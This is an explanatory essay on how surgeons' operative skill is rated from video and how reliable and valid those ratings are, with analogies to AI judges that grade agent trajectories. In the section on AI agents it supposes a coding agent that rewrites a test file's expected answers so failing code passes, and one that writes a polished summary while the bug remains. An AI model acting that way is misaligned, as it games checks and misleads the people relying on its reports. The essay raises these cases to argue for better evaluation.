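# What automated surgical skill rating teaches about grading how AI agents perform tasks

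## What a surgical skill rating is and how it resembles grading an AI agent

A surgical skill rating is a score for how a surgeon operates. The rater usually works from video and does not know what later happened to the patient. Some of the best-known ratings come from gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity in which the surgeon makes a small pouch out of the stomach and joins it to the small bowel. A surgeon in Michigan submits a video of one of these operations, and another surgeon, who does not know who is operating, scores it from 1 to 5. A 1 means the skill of a doctor in training and a 5 means that of a master surgeon, according to the University Record's *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success*.

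Surgeons have rated videos of one another's operations for decades, and since the 2010s engineers have trained software to copy those ratings. AI models now grade other AI systems similarly, by reviewing a record of how a task was done and scoring it. Surgical rating has a longer history, which includes studies that followed patients after the scored operations.

### What the rater scores

Many of the scales in use descend from the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), an examination developed by a group in Toronto in the 1990s. Trainees moved between stations and had a fixed time at each to perform a set procedure on a bench model or a live animal. The tasks included cutting out a skin lesion, sewing bowel together by hand and controlling bleeding from the body's largest vein (Niitsu, Hirabayashi and colleagues, 2012, *Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical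 Skills (OSATS) global rating scale*). An examiner filled in a checklist for that particular operation and a global rating scale with seven items general enough to fit any operation.

Moorthy, Munz and colleagues (2003), in *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery*, reprint the global scale. Its authors wrote descriptions, known as anchors, for scores of 1, 3 and 5, and left 2 and 4 to the examiner's judgement. In shortened form:

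| Item | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | Frequent needless force, or damage from misused instruments | Careful, with occasional accidental damage | Appropriate handling throughout, very little damage |
| Time and motion | Many wasted moves | Efficient, some wasted moves | No wasted moves |
| Instrument handling | Tentative or awkward again and again | Competent, now and then stiff | Fluid |
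| Knowledge of instruments | Often asks for or uses the wrong one | Knows most names, picks the right tool | Plainly familiar with all of them |
| Use of assistants | Places them badly or forgets them | Good use most of the time | Best use at every point |
| Flow and forward planning | Often stops, or has to discuss the next move | Plans ahead, makes steady progress | Clear plan, effortless transitions |
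| Knowledge of the procedure | Needs instruction at most steps | Knows the important parts | Knows every part |

The total score ranges from 7 to 35. Only the first item mentions damage. The other six describe what the surgeon knows or how the work looks, and how much of that matters to a patient is an open question. Fluid hand movements may be a sign of control, or they may be style, a feature that raters reward but that makes no difference to the result.

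Raters who work from video often use a shorter list of items. *Added value of 3D-vision during robotic pancreatoduodenectomy anastomoses in biotissue (LAEBOT 3D2D)* reproduces one that covers gentleness, time and motion, instrument handling, flow, tissue exposure and an overall summary, on a scale from "Deficient/Traumatic" to "Master/Flawless". It omits the items on assistants and knowledge, presumably because a camera inside the abdomen shows little of either. In *Video Grading of Pancreatic Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy*, two graders, one of whom had trained in the method for ten days, used the same six items. The videos were labelled only with a random four-digit code, so the graders didn't know the surgeon, the hospital or the patient's outcome.

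For *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues (2023) searched for every tool that had been used on videos of keyhole surgery in living patients, and found 41 in 55 studies. Twenty-one studies used global scales of the OSATS type, such as GOALS (the Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills). GEARS (the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills) is the counterpart of GOALS for robotic surgery, which the review left out. Thirty-one studies used procedure-specific tools, with which the rater scores each step of one kind of operation. Six used error counts, in which a reviewer logs each mistake with a system such as OCHRA (Observational Clinical Human Reliability Assessment) or GERT (the Generic Error Rating Tool). Three studies used software.

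Researchers have long disagreed about whether checklists or global rating scales work better. Martin, Regehr, Reznick and colleagues (1997), in *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, tested twenty trainees in parallel examinations on animals and on bench models. The global ratings distinguished levels of training in both formats, and the checklists did not. Later evidence is more mixed. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, report that across many studies raters agreed slightly better on checklists, while global ratings were more consistent across items and stations. They also warn that checklist items often reward thoroughness over the actions that distinguish a competent doctor. Anyone who writes a scoring rubric for an AI model faces the same trade-off between checklists and global ratings.

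A skill score means little unless the reader knows which rating form produced it. In *A New Procedure-Based Assessment of Operative Skills in Gastric Bypass Surgery*, twelve expert surgeons used three rating forms to score fragments of gastric bypass videos. Beginners averaged 1.84 on OSATS and 2.78 on BOSATS, a form derived from it for obesity surgery, but both forms ranked beginners, intermediates and experts in the same order.

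### Why surgeons score manner at all

Rating a surgeon's skill from video is conduct grading, which scores how someone carried out a task. The obvious alternative, counting complications, is outcome grading, which scores the end result.

Complications are a poor measure of an individual surgeon's skill. They can come late, and Moorthy and colleagues give the example of a cancer that returns years after a badly performed resection. Complications also depend on the patient. A frail person can do badly after an excellent operation, so researchers have to risk-adjust the figures, or correct for how sick the patients were beforehand. Niitsu and colleagues note that blood loss and operating time, two traditional substitutes, also depend on the patient.

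Many complications are also rare. In one study of 37,074 patients that Grüter and colleagues include, even the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had leaks from the stomach or bowel in 0.65% of cases. At that rate, a surgeon who does a hundred operations a year would see about one leak every eighteen months. It would take many years to tell that surgeon apart from one with half the rate, and by then both may operate quite differently from how they do now.

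A trainee also needs to know what to change, and a complication rate is no help there. *Doing well*, a study of supervisors' written comments on trainees, quotes one that blames excessive force for holes in the lining of the abdomen and advises the trainee to "improve gentle manipulation of tissue". That is something a person can practise. (Comments with technical content turned out to be scarcer than one would hope.)

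Conduct grading can also pick up near misses, which don't appear in complication figures. *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions* describes how the organisers of an oesophageal surgery trial scored videos from participating surgeons. They used a modified OSATS with an extra item for technical safety. A middling score on that item means that "potential harms were narrowly avoided".

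On a bench model, examiners can have both kinds of grade at once. Moorthy and colleagues describe researchers who measured how much a sewn blood vessel leaked, or pulled on finished knots with a tensiometer. These results are available immediately, and no patient's condition affects them. In one study with six bench tasks, OSATS scores correlated with the quality of the finished work. This is encouraging, though the quality of bench work is very different from a patient's recovery.

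### The same choice with AI agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The full record of those steps is its trajectory, which corresponds to the surgical video. An AI judge, or critic, is an AI model that scores another AI system's work.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a function that calculates sales tax, and will accept the repair if automated tests pass. The agent tries two fixes, and both fail. It then opens the test file and changes the expected answers to match what the broken function returns. Every test now passes, so the agent gets full marks under outcome grading. A judge that grades conduct could catch the edit if it reads the trajectory and treats that step as the one that matters.

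Grading conduct can also fail. Another agent might read every relevant file, explain each move and finish with a tidy summary, while the tax function still returns the wrong figure. A judge who rewards tidiness would grade this agent highly, just as a rater who rewards fluid hand movements could give a high score to a surgeon whose operation went badly.

A rating also depends on which record the judge reads. Surgeons write a note after each operation, and *Evolution of the digital operating room* (Cheikh Youssef, Haram and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2011 study that compared such notes with video of the same gallbladder removals. Many of the notes left out steps. An AI judge that sees only an agent's closing report is like someone who reads the surgeon's note without watching the video.

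The two fields have somewhat different reasons for looking at conduct. A surgeon's results come in slowly, whereas a test suite runs in seconds. With agents, the worry is more often that the quick result poorly reflects what the user wanted, or that the task, such as writing a research memo, has no test. Near misses are a reason to look at conduct in both fields. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and a backup restores it, the outcome is fine even though the agent acted badly.

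### Reliability, validity and the use of a score

Reliability is consistency. A rating is reliable if the same performance gets about the same score from a different rater, or from the same rater on another day. For numerical scores researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances. It runs from 0 to 1. For categories such as pass and fail they often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

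κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction can be large. If two raters each pass 90% of all videos, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90% of videos, kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Cook and Hatala imagine a suturing test that measures only sterile technique. Senior doctors would outscore students because they are better at both skills, and an investigator might conclude that the test works. Comparing experts with novices therefore provides weak evidence that a test measures the intended skill, but it is the most common kind of evidence. For example, Niitsu and colleagues found that the OSATS scores of ten trainees in a Hiroshima hospital rose with each year of training, but the supervisors who gave the scores knew which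 year each trainee was in.

The suturing example lacks validity. The testing standards of three American professional bodies define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends this definition, though some theorists would rather keep the meaning of a score separate from the justification for using it. On the standard definition, nobody can call OSATS valid or invalid without saying what the score is for.

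Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this idea into a working method. Kane argued that researchers had plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence but very little on which kind to collect, so they were likely to collect whatever was easiest. Kane proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision, including its assumptions (the interpretive argument), and then testing the most doubtful assumptions (the validity argument).

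Cook and Hatala set out four inferences in such a chain, and a rating of the gastric bypass video depends on all of them. The score must capture what happened in the video (scoring), hold for other raters and other videos of the same surgeon (generalization), and relate to how the surgeon does with real patients when not being recorded (extrapolation). Decisions based on the score must also do more good than harm (implications). An AI judge's score depends on the same four inferences, with trajectories in place of videos and users in place of patients.

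How strong the evidence for a rating must be depends on how the rating will be used. Cook and Hatala consider a checklist for lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the spinal cord. They judge the evidence good enough for deciding whether a first-year trainee may try the procedure on a patient under supervision, but insufficient for certifying neurologists to do it alone. Shakir, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, similarly conclude that their 69-item checklist for preparing a surgical robot is fit for feedback during training, but that the evidence does not yet justify using it for accreditation. Agreement between raters was high, with an ICC of 0.91 for the average of three raters, and the median score of 51 participants rose from 43 to 58 over a four-day course.

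Certification adds another difficulty because someone has to choose a pass mark. In an assessment called OPERATE, described in American College of Surgeons (2023) guidance, 6% of novices and only 33% of experts met the pass mark. The scores may well separate the two groups, but requiring that pass mark for a licence to operate would exclude two thirds of the experts. Kane makes the general point that evidence for what a score means does not validate a use of that score, and that bad consequences can make a use unacceptable.

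Evidence that a skill rating predicts patient outcomes has to come from following up patients, and there is less of it. Grüter and colleagues found that developers had checked 26 tools against surgeons' experience, while only twelve studies compared scores with clinical outcomes. Eleven of the twelve found some favourable association, but in one of those eleven, higher scores on some steps of a stomach operation were also associated with more leaks. The studies also measured many outcomes each, which made them more likely to find at least one favourable association by chance.

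Studies of skill ratings therefore need to test whether raters agree, whether their scores predict results, and whether raising someone's score improves that person's results. Scores can predict results even if raising them doesn't improve results. For example, experienced surgeons may move fluidly because they know the anatomy, and that knowledge may be what protects their patients. Their scores would then predict good outcomes, but a course that taught only fluid movement would raise scores without helping patients. Similarly, training an agent on a judge's score could raise the score without improving the agent's work if the agent only learns to write reassuring notes between its steps.

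## How far human raters agree with one another

Two surgeons who watch the same operation often score it differently. *Evaluation of a Modified Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills Tool* reports that inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.72 in the original tests of OSATS on bench models and live animals. It also reports only fair agreement among reviewers using a version adapted for trainees who stitch children's cuts in an emergency department. Such figures are hard to compare because researchers measure agreement with several statistics, and the same scores can show good agreement on one and very poor agreement on another.

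### Similar scores, different verdicts

In *Self-directed learning by video as a means to improve technical skills* (2021), Chartrand, Soucisse and colleagues filmed 22 surgical residents in Montreal sewing two ends of pig bowel together at the start of a trial and about three weeks later. Two experienced surgeons independently scored all 44 videos on the OSATS global scale. They also passed or failed each one based on their overall impression, without a cut-off score.

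Their total scores correlated at 0.58, which sounds respectable. Their verdicts matched on 68% of the videos. But both surgeons passed most of what they saw, so chance alone would have produced a match on 64%. That puts Cohen's kappa close to zero:

κ = (0.68 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.04 / 0.36 ≈ 0.11

The unrounded figure is 0.105, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.41. With so few videos, the true value could be zero or moderate. But in this sample, nearly a third of the videos would have received a different verdict from a different examiner.

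A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a constant gap between them doesn't affect it. Suppose rater A gives five videos 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 points out of 35, and rater B gives the same videos 15, 17, 19, 21 and 23. The correlation is a perfect 1. But if the pass mark is 22, A passes four videos and B passes one. They give the same verdict on only two videos, and kappa is 0.12, about as low as in Montreal.

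A difference in strictness can't explain the disagreement in Montreal, because each surgeon passed about three quarters of the videos, but they often failed different people. A correlation of 0.58 is low enough to allow this, and examiners who decide on overall impression can weigh the same faults differently. Agreement also varied a lot between items. The two surgeons' scores correlated at 0.54 for flow of the operation and at 0.11 for knowledge of instruments. The videos were silent and showed only gloved hands, so they probably gave the raters little evidence for judging knowledge of instruments.

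Error counts have a similar problem. Two reviewers might each log five errors in an operation but have only two in common. Their totals match, but they agree on only a quarter of the eight distinct errors they logged. *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery* therefore calculated the percentage of matched errors before and after sessions in which the two raters compared their annotations and set common thresholds.

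### What goes into an ICC

The intraclass correlation can take strictness into account, but only in one of its versions. If every rater has scored every performance, the variance of the scores has three parts. P is the variance between performances, R is the variance in strictness between raters, and E is everything else, such as lapses of attention or one rater's particular dislike of one surgeon's technique. The two common versions for a single rater are:

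ICC for absolute agreement = P / (P + R + E)

ICC for consistency = P / (P + E)

For raters A and B above, P is 10, R is 12.5 and E is zero. Their consistency ICC is 1 and their absolute-agreement ICC is 0.44. Consistency is enough if the same raters score every surgeon and the scores are used only to rank them. Setting a pass mark requires absolute agreement. When a paper reports "the ICC" without saying which version it used, readers can't tell which kind of agreement was measured.

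Besides strictness, an ICC depends on how much the performances differ. If R + E is 4, performances with a variance of 16 produce an ICC of 0.80. More uniform performances, with a variance of 4, produce an ICC of 0.50, even though the raters are just as careful.

Kramp, van Det and colleagues (2015), in *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment*, report an ICC of 0.78 for OSATS among surgeons and senior trainees. They used three videos of gallbladder removal, chosen so that the operators would differ in skill. The trainees in the videos had done three, nine and 27 of these operations. Even with such large differences in experience, individual raters' scores for the most experienced trainee ran from 50% to 100% of the scale, and OSATS scores did not reliably separate the trainee who had done nine operations from the one who had done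 27. Kramp and colleagues also dropped one rater for giving every item the same score on four of nine forms. An ICC from videos like these is weak evidence of how well surgeons could tell one competent colleague from another.

P represents whatever differences between performances the raters agree on, so a shared preference for fluid hand movements raises the ICC just as shared insight into surgical skill would.

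### How many raters a video needs

Supervisors in American hospitals often rate a trainee after an operation by answering a single question, such as how much help the trainee needed. In *How Reliable are Single-Question Workplace-Based Assessments in Surgery?* (Gates, Krumm and colleagues, 2024), nine faculty surgeons watched videos of six operations by residents and rated them on several of these single-question scales, covering performance, autonomy and readiness to work with less supervision. The absolute-agreement ICCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.47. An ICC of 0.40, the middle of that range, means that 60% of the variation in scores comes from something other than the performance.

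Averaging over several raters helps, because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters from the reliability r of a single one:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.40, two raters reach 0.57 and three reach 0.67. It takes six to reach 0.80, a common threshold for decisions that matter:

6 × 0.40 / (1 + 5 × 0.40) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.80

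Each video would need five surgeons to rate it at one end of the range that Gates and colleagues found, and nine at the other. Few hospitals could spare that many.

The formula also works backwards, so a reader can estimate a single rater's reliability from a paper that reports the reliability of an average. Shakir and colleagues obtained an ICC of 0.91 for the mean of three raters using their robot set-up checklist. The ICC for a single rater would have been about 0.77, which is still good and perhaps unsurprising for a checklist of set-up steps.

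Spearman–Brown assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Averaging does not remove a tendency that all the raters share, such as favoring fluid hand movements. Adding raters then measures that shared preference more precisely.

### How many operations a surgeon needs

Six raters may be enough to determine how well a surgeon performed in one video. But some patients are harder to operate on than others, and surgeons have better and worse days, so no number of raters scoring one operation can determine how well the surgeon performed in another.

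Generalizability theory deals with this by estimating each source of variation separately. Researchers first run a generalizability study, which works out how much of the variance in scores comes from surgeons, cases, raters and their combinations. They then use the results in a decision study, which calculates how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of cases and raters. In a simple design, where each case gets its own raters, the formula is:

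reliability = S / (S + C/c + E/(c × n))

S is the variance between surgeons, C is the variance between one surgeon's cases, and E is disagreement between raters plus whatever is left over. The number of cases is c, and n is the number of raters for each case. Suppose S is 40, C is 30 and E is 30:

| Cases per surgeon | Raters per case | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
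| 1 | Unlimited | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |

Six ratings have a reliability of 0.53 if they are all of the same case and 0.80 if each is of a different case. A study with one video per surgeon cannot detect this difference. Its raters would agree on 70 of the 100 units of variance, so the researchers would report an ICC of 0.70. As a measure of the surgeon, however, one rater's score would have a reliability of 0.40, and adding raters for the same case could never raise it above 0.57.

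The largest body of data on how much cases matter in practice comes from SIMPL, a smartphone app that supervisors and residents each use to rate an operation within 72 hours. *Reliability of a workplace-based assessment* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed 356,038 SIMPL evaluations of 4,616 residents in 94 American training programmes. Reliability was a little above 0.70 with three different procedures per resident. Reaching 0.80 took ten different procedures for residents in their second year and 15 to 17 for those in later years, who are harder to tell apart because they are more alike. More than half of the residents had ratings on fewer than ten different procedures over their whole training.

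Those numbers are probably too low. Sun and colleagues treated raters as a fixed part of the system, so their calculation leaves out the effect of which supervisor a resident happens to get. They cite an earlier analysis of SIMPL that allowed for differences between raters. In that analysis, Williams and colleagues found that residents needed 60 ratings for autonomy and 40 for performance, though these counts include repeats of the same procedure.

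Reliability can be low even when experienced raters judge something concrete. *Development of a reliable surgical quality assurance tool for gastrectomy* (Harris, Butterworth and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for checking whether surgeons in a stomach cancer trial had removed all the lymph nodes that the protocol required. The tool has 19 items for anatomical landmarks, plus an overall judgement. Three experienced surgeons, from Britain, South Korea and Japan, trained together and then used it on photographs from 62 operations.

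Harris and colleagues found an overall reliability of 0.557 with all three assessors and 0.339 for a single assessor, so their description of the tool as reliable is generous. Their decision study estimated that reaching 0.80 would take 13 assessors. Spearman–Brown gives about eight, starting from 0.339. The decision study's estimate is higher because it also treats the items as a sample from a larger set of possible items, and extra assessors don't remove all of that error. One assessor stood out from the others, and had both the least experience of this kind of checking and the longest gap between the training session and the ratings. Assessors also marked 11% of all entries as impossible to judge from the photographs, because of blurring or an obstructed view, and said afterwards that short video clips would have been better.

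A rating scale can distinguish participants well in one task and poorly in another. In *Simulation-based assessment of robotic cardiac surgery skills*, differences between participants accounted for 47% of the variance in scores for closing an atrium (one of the heart's upper chambers), 27% for placing stitches in the mitral valve, and 4% for dissecting an artery from the chest wall. Differences in strictness between raters accounted for 21% to 34%. The scale's five items had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items move together) of at least 0.91 in all three tasks. But a high alpha doesn't mean that raters agree, because it can arise when a rater who likes a performance gives it high marks on every item.

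Some organisers have planned to use several raters and several cases for each surgeon. *Standardization of D2 lymphadenectomy and surgical quality control*, the protocol for a Korean trial of stomach cancer surgery, set a target of six videos from each surgeon who wanted to take part and five independent reviewers for each video, or thirty reviews per surgeon. The planners had no earlier research on how many reviews they needed, so they chose what seemed realistic.

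### What noise does to a correlation

Unreliable ratings also make it harder to find out whether skill affects patients. Random error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them. Statisticians call this attenuation, and the rule is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the skill ratings have a reliability of 0.40 and the surgeons' complication rates, which rest on a limited number of patients, have a reliability of 0.50. Even if skill completely determined complications, the expected correlation between the two measures would be only about 0.45, the square root of 0.40 × 0.50. If the true correlation were 0.60, the expected correlation would be about 0.27, which a study of twenty or thirty surgeons could easily fail to detect. Raising the reliability of the ratings to 0.80 would raise the maximum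 expected correlation to 0.63.

If a study uses one rater and one video per surgeon, finding no link between ratings and outcomes is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But researchers can use attenuation to excuse almost any disappointing correlation. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates the true correlation only if those reliabilities are right. For claims about surgeons, the rating's reliability should be measured across cases. An ICC from several raters of the same video is usually higher, so using it understates the noise. The same ceiling on correlation applies to automated raters that copy human scores and to AI judges that researchers check against human graders.

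### Can a crowd replace the surgeons?

Surgeons' time is the main obstacle to collecting more ratings. One response is to hire many untrained people online and average their scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single layperson's ratings had a reliability of 0.20, the mean of thirty laypeople's ratings would have a reliability of 0.88.

Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023), in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, acknowledge that crowds in early studies consistently picked out the best and worst performers. But those crowds watched basic exercises, such as moving pegs with keyhole instruments, and the novices and experts they rated differed far more in skill than the people an examiner normally has to tell apart. In another early study, by Ghani and colleagues, the crowd watched real prostate operations and also identified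 differences in skill. Olsen and colleagues object that the surgeons whose ratings were compared with the crowd's had no standardised training as raters.

Two studies from 2023 had raters score harder material. *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) used eight videos of keyhole surgery to remove the oesophagus, one of the more difficult operations in the abdomen and chest, cut into 64 clips of up to ten minutes. Two expert surgeons and more than thirty crowd workers scored each clip on four items of GOALS, the scale for keyhole surgery, for a total between 4 and 20. The crowd workers finished 1,984 ratings in under two days, while the experts, who also scored the full-length videos, took three and a half months.

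The experts and the crowd both gave the clips an average score of 14.34, but they agreed poorly on individual clips. The ICC between the two groups was 0.18, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the matching averages don't show that the crowd could replace the experts. The experts' scores for individual clips ranged from 7.50 to 19.50, while the crowd's ranged from 12.84 to 15.63.

A crowd's average score can match the experts' even if no one in the crowd can tell a good clip from a bad one. If everyone guessed around 14, the crowd's overall average would still match, and its scores for individual clips would bunch tightly around 14, much as they did. Some bunching is natural, because an average of thirty people's scores varies less than an average of two. The crowd agrees with the experts only if it gives high scores to the same clips.

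The experts' scores are an imperfect standard for judging the crowd. Only two experts rated each clip, so noise in their scores limits how closely anyone could match them. Their GOALS scores didn't rise with the surgical team's experience either. But those scores correlated at 0.76 with the scores the same experts gave the full operations on a more detailed form made for this procedure, whereas the crowd's correlated at 0.19. The 0.76 may be partly due to the same experts giving both sets of scores, and with eight operations both figures are very uncertain.

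Olsen and colleagues had 149 laypeople and two experienced surgeons rate videos of exercises on a simulator. The laypeople came from a Danish panel of volunteer patients with a median age of 65. The videos showed five novices, five surgeons who had robotic experience but had never done this operation, and five who did it regularly. Everyone watched the first five minutes of each exercise. Inter-rater reliability was 0.29 among the laypeople and 0.61 between the two surgeons, who had first practised on other videos until they agreed on a standard. The second surgeon still tended to score several points lower than the first. The two surgeons' scores separated the novices from the experienced operators, but not from the middle group. The laypeople's scores separated groups in only one comparison, on one exercise.

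After each video, the laypeople also said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the experienced surgeons'. The 25 participants with some health education were no closer to the surgeons' scores than the other laypeople and, if anything, were slightly further away.

Familiarity with the operating room may matter more than a surgical qualification. Kramp and colleagues also asked six scrub nurses, each of whom had assisted at fifty or more gallbladder removals, to score their three videos. The nurses ranked the trainees in the same order as the surgeons did, and adding their ratings raised the ICCs. However, the three performances differed greatly in quality, which made them easier to rank, and an untrained crowd might also have put them in that order. The evidence that crowds can rate difficult operations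 performed by people of similar skill is poor.

### Surgeons who rate themselves

Asking surgeons to score their own videos would be cheaper still. In *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020) compared self-ratings with peer ratings for 25 surgeons, who each submitted a video of a sleeve gastrectomy, an operation that removes most of the stomach to treat obesity. The self-ratings ranged from 2.5 to 5 on a five-point scale.

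The researchers divided each surgeon's self-rating by the peer rating and compared the top and bottom quarters. The six surgeons with the highest ratios had an average ratio of 1.58 and an average peer score of 2.98. The six with the lowest had an average ratio of 0.94, so they rated themselves slightly lower than their peers did, and an average peer score of 3.79. Complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy were similar in the two groups. After gastric bypass, which is more complex, 0.65% of the over-raters' patients had leaks, compared with 0.27% of the other group's.

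The leaks in the over-rating group may reflect lower skill rather than poor self-awareness. The ratio divides a surgeon's self-rating by the peer score, so a low peer score can put a surgeon in that group even if the self-rating is ordinary. The comparison therefore partly sorts surgeons by how good their peers thought they were. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare surgeons with the same peer score but different self-ratings, which is hard to do with 25 people.

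Residents tend to err in the other direction, and in the SIMPL data they consistently rated themselves lower than their supervisors did. Sun and colleagues used the attenuation rule to estimate how strongly the two sets of ratings would correlate without random error. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for autonomy, but for performance they ranged from 0.63 among second-year residents down to 0.45 among fifth-years. If the correction is right, random error can't explain correlations that low, and the residents and their supervisors seem to have been judging partly different things.

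### From feedback to certification

By early 2013 researchers had published 29 studies evaluating OSATS as an assessment tool. Together they give reasonable support for using it to give trainees feedback, but much weaker support for using it in high-stakes examinations. There was evidence on agreement between raters, but little on whether scores would be similar for other tasks or on other occasions, and none linking results from the multi-station examination to performance in real clinical settings. Nobody had studied the consequences of decisions based on the scores.

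The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons in the United States, has never rigorously assessed how they operate. In its early years it sent examiners to watch candidates at work, but soon gave this up as impractical. It now relies on written and oral examinations, and on residency programme directors to vouch for a candidate's technical skill. In June 2021 it began a six-month pilot of video review. The aim, according to *ABS to Explore Video-Based Assessment in Pilot Program Launching June 2021*, was to see whether video review could become part of continuous certification, through which surgeons keep their certificates.

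*An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment* (Pryor, Lendvay and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot in which the Board invited 546 surgeons and randomly assigned them to three commercial video platforms. Each surgeon was asked to upload three videos of their own keyhole or robotic operations, and to use OSATS and written comments to review six videos by others without knowing who was operating. With full participation, each surgeon would have received six ratings spread over three cases, which is a sensible design. In practice, 274 surgeons took an active part. Some surgeons ran into hospital firewalls, failed recordings or patients who did not consent to filming.

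Those who answered the survey afterwards were mostly positive:

| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Peer feedback would help their practice | 74% |
| Video review in continuous certification could improve surgeons' skills | 70% |
| It could help identify and retrain underperforming surgeons | About two thirds |
| It should be part of continuous certification | 77% |
| It should be part of initial certification | 58% |
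| Open surgery, which has no built-in camera, is a barrier | 86% |

Only 169 people completed the survey. They had volunteered because the idea interested them, and the Board gave participants credit towards their continuing education requirements. Pryor and colleagues acknowledge that all this probably inflated the support. They report what the surgeons thought of the ratings but not how far the ratings agreed. They recommend video review for feedback, as a low-stakes exercise in which participation is what matters, and say that rater training and reliability would need assessment if the stakes rose.

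The Board has not made video review a requirement since then. For 2026, the American Board of Surgery's *Continuous Certification Program Summary* lists a knowledge test, continuing education, a medical licence, hospital privileges and participation in a registry or other quality programme. The Board has turned to a different kind of rating for new surgeons. Candidates for its 2028 general surgery examination will have to submit a profile of "entrustable professional activities", which are assessments made during training of whether they can be trusted with particular parts of a surgeon's job. The American Board of Surgery's *Board Update* (2025) reports more than 525,000 of these assessments since July 2023. Gates and colleagues found individual workplace ratings of this general type so unreliable that they recommend combining ratings from many occasions and supervisors, which a profile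 can do.

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) is still developing a pass/fail video test, and the minutes of its *Video Based Assessment Task Force* (2025) describe the process. Experts list what a test of a given operation should measure, a wider group comments, and the result becomes a scoring form. The task force then trains raters and sets the pass mark from data and expert opinion. It also has to decide whether good work on one step can compensate for bad work on another. If it can, a candidate who damages the oesophagus but then sews very well might still pass.

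The first test, for an acid reflux operation, went into a pilot with surgeons finishing specialist fellowships in 2025. Each was to submit two videos, which is few if cases vary as much as the SIMPL data suggest. The task force wants board certification to require video assessment eventually, but by September 2025 SAGES had put the business plan for this on hold. At its March meeting, the group was looking for databases that pair videos with patient outcomes, so that researchers could test whether its scores predict those outcomes.

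## Studies in which higher-rated surgeons had better patient outcomes

Most of the evidence that patients do better with higher-rated surgeons comes from the US states of Michigan and Illinois. Hospitals in each state pool their results in a registry, so researchers could compare surgeons' ratings with complications that other people had already recorded.

### Gastric bypass in Michigan

For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues recruited 20 surgeons, who each chose one representative video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons scored each video blind, from 1 to 5, and the average scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared these averages with risk-adjusted results from a registry of 10,343 patients.

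The table compares the five lowest-rated surgeons with the five highest-rated. The rates for surgical-site and lung complications come from the Los Angeles Times' *In weight-loss surgery, skill matters. A lot* (2013).

| Outcome | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Surgical-site complications | 4.6% | 1.04% |
| Lung complications | 3.91% | 0.71% |
| Reoperation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
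| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Average operating time | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The difference in deaths is the least certain of these results. Surgeons in the bottom group averaged 53 gastric bypasses a year, and those in the top group averaged 157. Over the roughly six years of registry data, the bottom group had about 1,600 patients and the top group about 4,700. The death rates therefore correspond to about four deaths in the bottom group and two or three in the top group, while the complication rates are based on hundreds of events.

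The bottom group's rate of lung complications was 5.5 times the top group's. This gap was wider than the one for problems at the surgical site, which is odd because one would expect skill to matter most there. Slow surgeons keep patients under anaesthetic for longer, which might explain some of the gap. But better care on the ward, which a video of the operation doesn't show, would also prevent lung complications.

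Only 20 of the 63 surgeons took part. Birkmeyer called recruitment the hardest part of the study, because sending in a video for peers to rate is threatening (interview with Reames, *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes*, 2013). The volunteers may also have picked operations that went well. If so, the ratings describe each surgeon's better operations, and skill evidently still varied a great deal from surgeon to surgeon.

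Birkmeyer and colleagues called their findings preliminary. In a letter also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) objected that surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way, and that the link between skill and complications might not hold for operations with more varied techniques.

### Colectomy in Illinois

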